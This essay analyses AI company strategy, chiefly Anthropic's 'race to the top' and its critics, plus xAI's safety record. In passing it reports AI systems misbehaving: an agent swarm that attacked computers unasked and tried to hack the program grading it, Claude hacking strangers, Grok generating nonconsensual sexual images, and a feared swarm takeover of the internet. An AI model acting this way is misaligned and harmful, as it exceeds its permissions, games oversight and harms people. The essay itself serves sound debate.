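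SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the business now operates as SpaceXAI. It is still competing. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that it released a flagship model in August. That month Musk was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his explanation incomprehensible.

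xAI's safety record is poor. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and compared itself to Hitler. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). According to his complaint, he had warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

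Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026 over sexual images that Grok made of real people without their consent. Virginia's filing, quoted in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026), estimates that Grok produced three million sexualised images in ten days around the previous New Year, including about 23,000 of children. New Mexico sued Musk personally, as well as his companies, on 1 December, alleging that they ignored staff warnings, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026).

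The courts have not ruled on these claims, and the company has made some changes. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports improvements in the model released that September. Offensive posts and abusive images are a different kind of failure from losing control of a superintelligence, but they are among the easier problems an AI company has to solve. O'Shei points out that filters against such images are well-understood engineering, and they would have required far less of xAI than the precautions a company might need to take with a superintelligence while a rival was catching up.

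## Anthropic's case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

Former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. It became a counterweight to OpenAI, which had itself begun as one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began working in AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on the technology's risks and wondering whether he should be in the field at all. He explains his answer, and why he now wants AI to develop more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and a sequel that November.

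### How one company could lower everyone's risk

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on the choices people make, and that good choices could make the risks very small. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong.

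The argument so far explains only why Anthropic's own models might be safer. Adding one safe model to a field of dangerous ones doesn't make the others safer, so Amodei also claims that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk from the industry. He expects rivals to adopt the safety techniques it publishes and to match the practices that help it recruit. He also expects its published analyses of risk to improve public oversight. He calls this the race to the top, and insists that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

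Anthropic could therefore succeed without winning. But Amodei says a company does more to raise the others' standards when it leads, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The first might justify the second if the best safety practices were good enough, but Mowshowitz calls them woefully inadequate in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution will make AI acceptably safe, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

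Joe Carlsmith shares some of that pessimism, although he works at Anthropic. When he joined, he wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the safety problem quickly, even though people would struggle to check their work. If he is right, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still cause a catastrophe. If copying cut the risk from 40 to 35 per cent, that would be an enormous achievement, but the risk would still be far from "very small".

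### Why Amodei wants to slow down without stopping

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that progress sped up drastically from about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement).

The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed individual agents for the good of the group and tried to hack the program grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

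He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

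Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. In November, Amodei added an outline for American legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he thinks a pause would cause people to lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

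Amodei also thinks the pause that many people demanded in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

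This is a reasonable argument about research, although politicians could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws. But it is awkward for Anthropic, which was most reluctant to push the frontier in its early years, when by this reasoning reluctance did the least good. If what matters most is how long researchers have with models that are advanced enough to learn from but not yet advanced enough to cause a catastrophe, then speeding up the weak models of 2022 did little harm and may even have helped. Speeding up the models of 2026 uses up the time that matters most.

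### From reluctance to leadership

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams and resigned in about August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do any capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Over time, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

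Anthropic wanted to stay close to the leading AI developers because it thought safety research needed the most advanced models. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early outside account, this meant keeping up with competitors and perhaps speeding up the field.

Some early investors apparently got the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. Carlsmith says that breaking such a commitment would be bad, and a reason to doubt the company's other safety promises. But he thinks Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier was probably sincere, because the company took costly steps to avoid doing so. He distinguishes eventually giving up a sincere reluctance from breaking a promise.

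The distinction is harder to draw for Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which contained written commitments. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals might continue at the same speed and it would lose its influence over them. But that was equally true when the company made the commitment in 2023. Anyone relying on a later promise from Anthropic has to consider that it dropped this one as competition increased.

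In autumn 2026 the company reversed course. It let in the outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and, according to Zarkesh, moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh thinks it deserves great credit for this. The delay matters most for the argument about racing, because a company determined to stay ahead above all else would not have given up that time.

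### Whether rivals copied its safety practices

Amodei's most specific evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. Many recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to repeat this to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

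This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the recruits are telling rivals what Amodei asked them to say. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how important the practice is. The recruits might have argued for the practice inside the rival company, but they no longer work there.

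Customers can also push a company to lower its safety standards. Anthropic decided to end an arrangement under which it keeps none of a business customer's data, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh lists the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competitive pressure.

It is easier to put dates on responsible scaling policies and their equivalents at other companies.

| Company | First policy | Published |
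|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework | February 2025 |

The order of publication fits the race to the top, and the short gap before OpenAI's policy suggests that Anthropic at least affected the timing. But governments were pushing the companies in the same direction. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third, in Paris the following February. That deadline explains the dates of the last two policies better than a wish to match Anthropic. Anthropic may have influenced the governments too,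 by giving them an example of such a policy, though the evaluation group now called METR was promoting the same idea in 2023.

If OpenAI would have written the same framework a year later without Anthropic's example, then Anthropic brought it forward by one year, at a time when, by Amodei's own account, models were too weak to be very dangerous. The benefit is much larger if early adoption made the practice last, or if OpenAI would otherwise never have written a framework.

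It will be just as hard to tell whether Anthropic's example leads rivals to admit outside evaluators. Amodei notes that after Anthropic made its commitment, a White House agreement on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals now admit evaluators, they may be following Anthropic or the government, and the government may itself have been following Anthropic.

Companies that copy one another's promises may also copy decisions to weaken them. A rival that wants to loosen its own policy can now point out that the company best known for safety no longer promises to stop if others don't.

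### Evidence that Anthropic sped up the race

Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated AI in three ways. It has itself pushed the frontier. It has helped China, because Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. And it has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

The second charge has the most specific evidence, namely the fraudulent accounts described earlier. Anthropic didn't intend this, but it can create race pressure without meaning to. The more advanced its models are, the more its rivals can learn from them, including rivals it refuses to serve.

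On the first charge, Anthropic itself estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic has also agreed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and set up a team to design its own chips. Amodei gives AI's growing role in building its successors as a main reason for slowing down, yet his company has been at the forefront of that trend.

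The third charge is harder to judge. It is hard to find a response to an Anthropic release as clear as Google's response to ChatGPT. OpenAI has described the beginnings of recursive self-improvement in its own work, and might have reached that point at the same time without Anthropic. But companies that compete for the same customers watch one another closely, so the leader's progress probably affects how fast the others work.

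Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating AI in the past, and mentions Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models. Amodei did that work before Anthropic existed, so it is better evidence about the founders than about the effect of founding the company.

### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed hard to reconcile with its warnings. The first four were its chip team, its computing deals, Claude's share of AI development and the large amount of computing power Anthropic uses to accelerate its own research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's reply.

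Calvin objected to the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause, and to a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

The last three were about its dealings with the government. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from the letter. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

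Amodei thanked Calvin for the scrutiny. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them. He defended the rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He said the first four items were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down.

Amodei then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. It had supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, when regulation was very unpopular. It had put strict filters on its models to stop people using them to make biological weapons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. It had also clashed with the American defence department and given 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei thought these actions far outweighed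 the items on Calvin's list.

Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't suspect hidden schemes, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases.

The reply is persuasive about Anthropic's sincerity, since companies rarely turn away customers or delay a valuable product for show. But an expensive sacrifice can do little to reduce the risk, and a profitable decision can increase it. Holding back Mythos for four months helped only if Anthropic or the people defending computer systems used the time well and rivals did not release something worse in the meantime. To show that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, Amodei would need to compare how the decisions on the two lists affected the risk, but he mostly compared what they cost the company.

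Calling the first four items ordinary business doesn't help much either, because race pressure comes largely from ordinary business, such as buying computing power and building better models. Those four items may therefore have raised the risk more than the three for which Amodei took responsibility.

The remark about second place also conflicts with his November essay, where he says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep a good deal of its influence, and the case for leading has to rest on the extra influence that the lead provides.

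### When staying ahead feels like a duty

Zarkesh's explanation for all this starts from the founders' good intentions. Someone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromising on a safety principle then looks responsible whenever following it would make the company lose its position. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind.

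Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the American government.

The belief could still be correct. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, and the delayed training run shows that its leaders sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. But the belief can justify almost any step that keeps Anthropic in front, including steps that would make it less careful. Founders who reason this way need some limit on their actions that doesn't depend on how good they think they are.

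Zarkesh also thinks the belief makes cooperation harder. Like any entrant whose case depends on its rivals being worse, Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and China has already held back national and international agreements.

There is now some evidence that competitors are less hostile to caution than this view assumes. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. OpenAI went further by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. AI companies normally guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast the models are improving. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would follow, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure a true olive branch.

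Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may favour a speed limit based on perplexity partly because it would suit the company's competitive position. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safety filters affect what a model does. But the disclosure weakens an important defence of staying in the race. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that even if Anthropic ought to follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, it need not stop unilaterally, because some developers intended to keep going whatever anyone else did. If those developers are now willing to slow down together, Anthropic has less reason to assume it can't influence them.

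Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the essays of technology executives, is more sceptical of all of them. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The leading company has an interest in rules that keep its competitors behind it. Amodei's proposal may still be right, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast AI development should go.

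### What builders owe everyone else

Nate Soares wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

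A company could satisfy all five premises of the argument for entering and still fail this test. For example, Anthropic might lower the risk slightly by competing when it could lower it much more by using its position to make a global halt possible. Expected value would then also favour pursuing the halt, so Soares's demand doesn't depend on an unusual moral theory.

Soares thinks Anthropic falls short. He says Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. A company that wanted to change the circumstances would presumably answer plainly, because politicians are unlikely to restrain AI if its makers won't describe the danger.

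In Amodei's defence, he has proposed legal speed limits on his own industry and a global agreement, which is more than most chief executives do. He also considers a full pause undesirable, so it is consistent for him not to call for one. But he also claims that a pause is infeasible, and that depends partly on people who listen to him. A pause would become more feasible if the head of a leading AI company asked for one.

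The MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, accuses the company of hypocrisy more directly. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and object that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported that month. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. That breadth makes the charge harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. It also makes the signatures weak evidence about what Anthropic should do, since the signatories presumably disagree about whether it should stop racing or stop warning.

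### A lead that may be too short to use

The most detailed criticism came from the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), who inferred the company's real plan from its behaviour in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead for safety research, and finally complete a rapid burst of self-improvement to attempt a pivotal act.

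Amodei rejects almost exactly this interpretation of the race to the top. CA23's reading does help explain why a company would invest so heavily in self-improving AI while warning about it, but a simpler explanation would be that the company wants to keep up with OpenAI.

CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants several points in its favour. Making humanity permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and this is one of the few fully worked-out plans for doing so. It might even be the best plan available if there were hardly any danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. CA23 also accepts that Anthropic's models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices in ways that would not have happened without it, which carries some weight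 coming from a critic.

But the plan needs a lead that is long enough to use, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. If a month of preparation is worth the same whenever it comes, competition from Anthropic would cancel the benefit of a month's lead if it had brought advanced AI forward by just one month since 2021. A month could be worth far more when very capable AI systems are doing the research. Holden Karnofsky values a lead for this reason, but he was imagining one of several months.

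A short lead is less of a problem for the strategy Amodei actually describes, because rivals can copy a safety method from a company that is level with them or slightly behind. But it weakens the case for moving much faster to stay in front.

### Whether to take the job

People deciding whether to work at Anthropic don't have to settle all of this first. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the company does more good than harm, but he doesn't think this decides whether he should work there. He sees the good as coming mostly from work that frontier developers are unusually well placed to do, such as studying frightening behaviour in the most advanced models and sharing the results.

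Even if joining a harmful company would do good on balance, he says, taking part might still be impermissible. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for at least some of the people he knows, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

He thinks Anthropic, his employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

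One reader of his post asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to stop. They would find that difficult because, according to Fortune (October 2026), the structure Anthropic set out before selling shares to the public leaves outside shareholders with almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control most other votes. The founders therefore have more freedom to stop than most executives, though stopping would destroy much of the value of their staff's shares.

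Another reader thought the post read like a full justification for not taking the job, and said Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and everyone else. Carlsmith does discuss restraint, and agrees it is extremely important. But he thinks safety research is needed as well, since a pause mostly provides time for it, and that some of the best ways to promote restraint, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger, are open to people inside the companies.

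To avoid becoming biased, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and write freely about AI except when describing his work there. Zarkesh's experience suggests that such precautions are sensible but may not be enough. Zarkesh already questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but recognised the full extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people outside.
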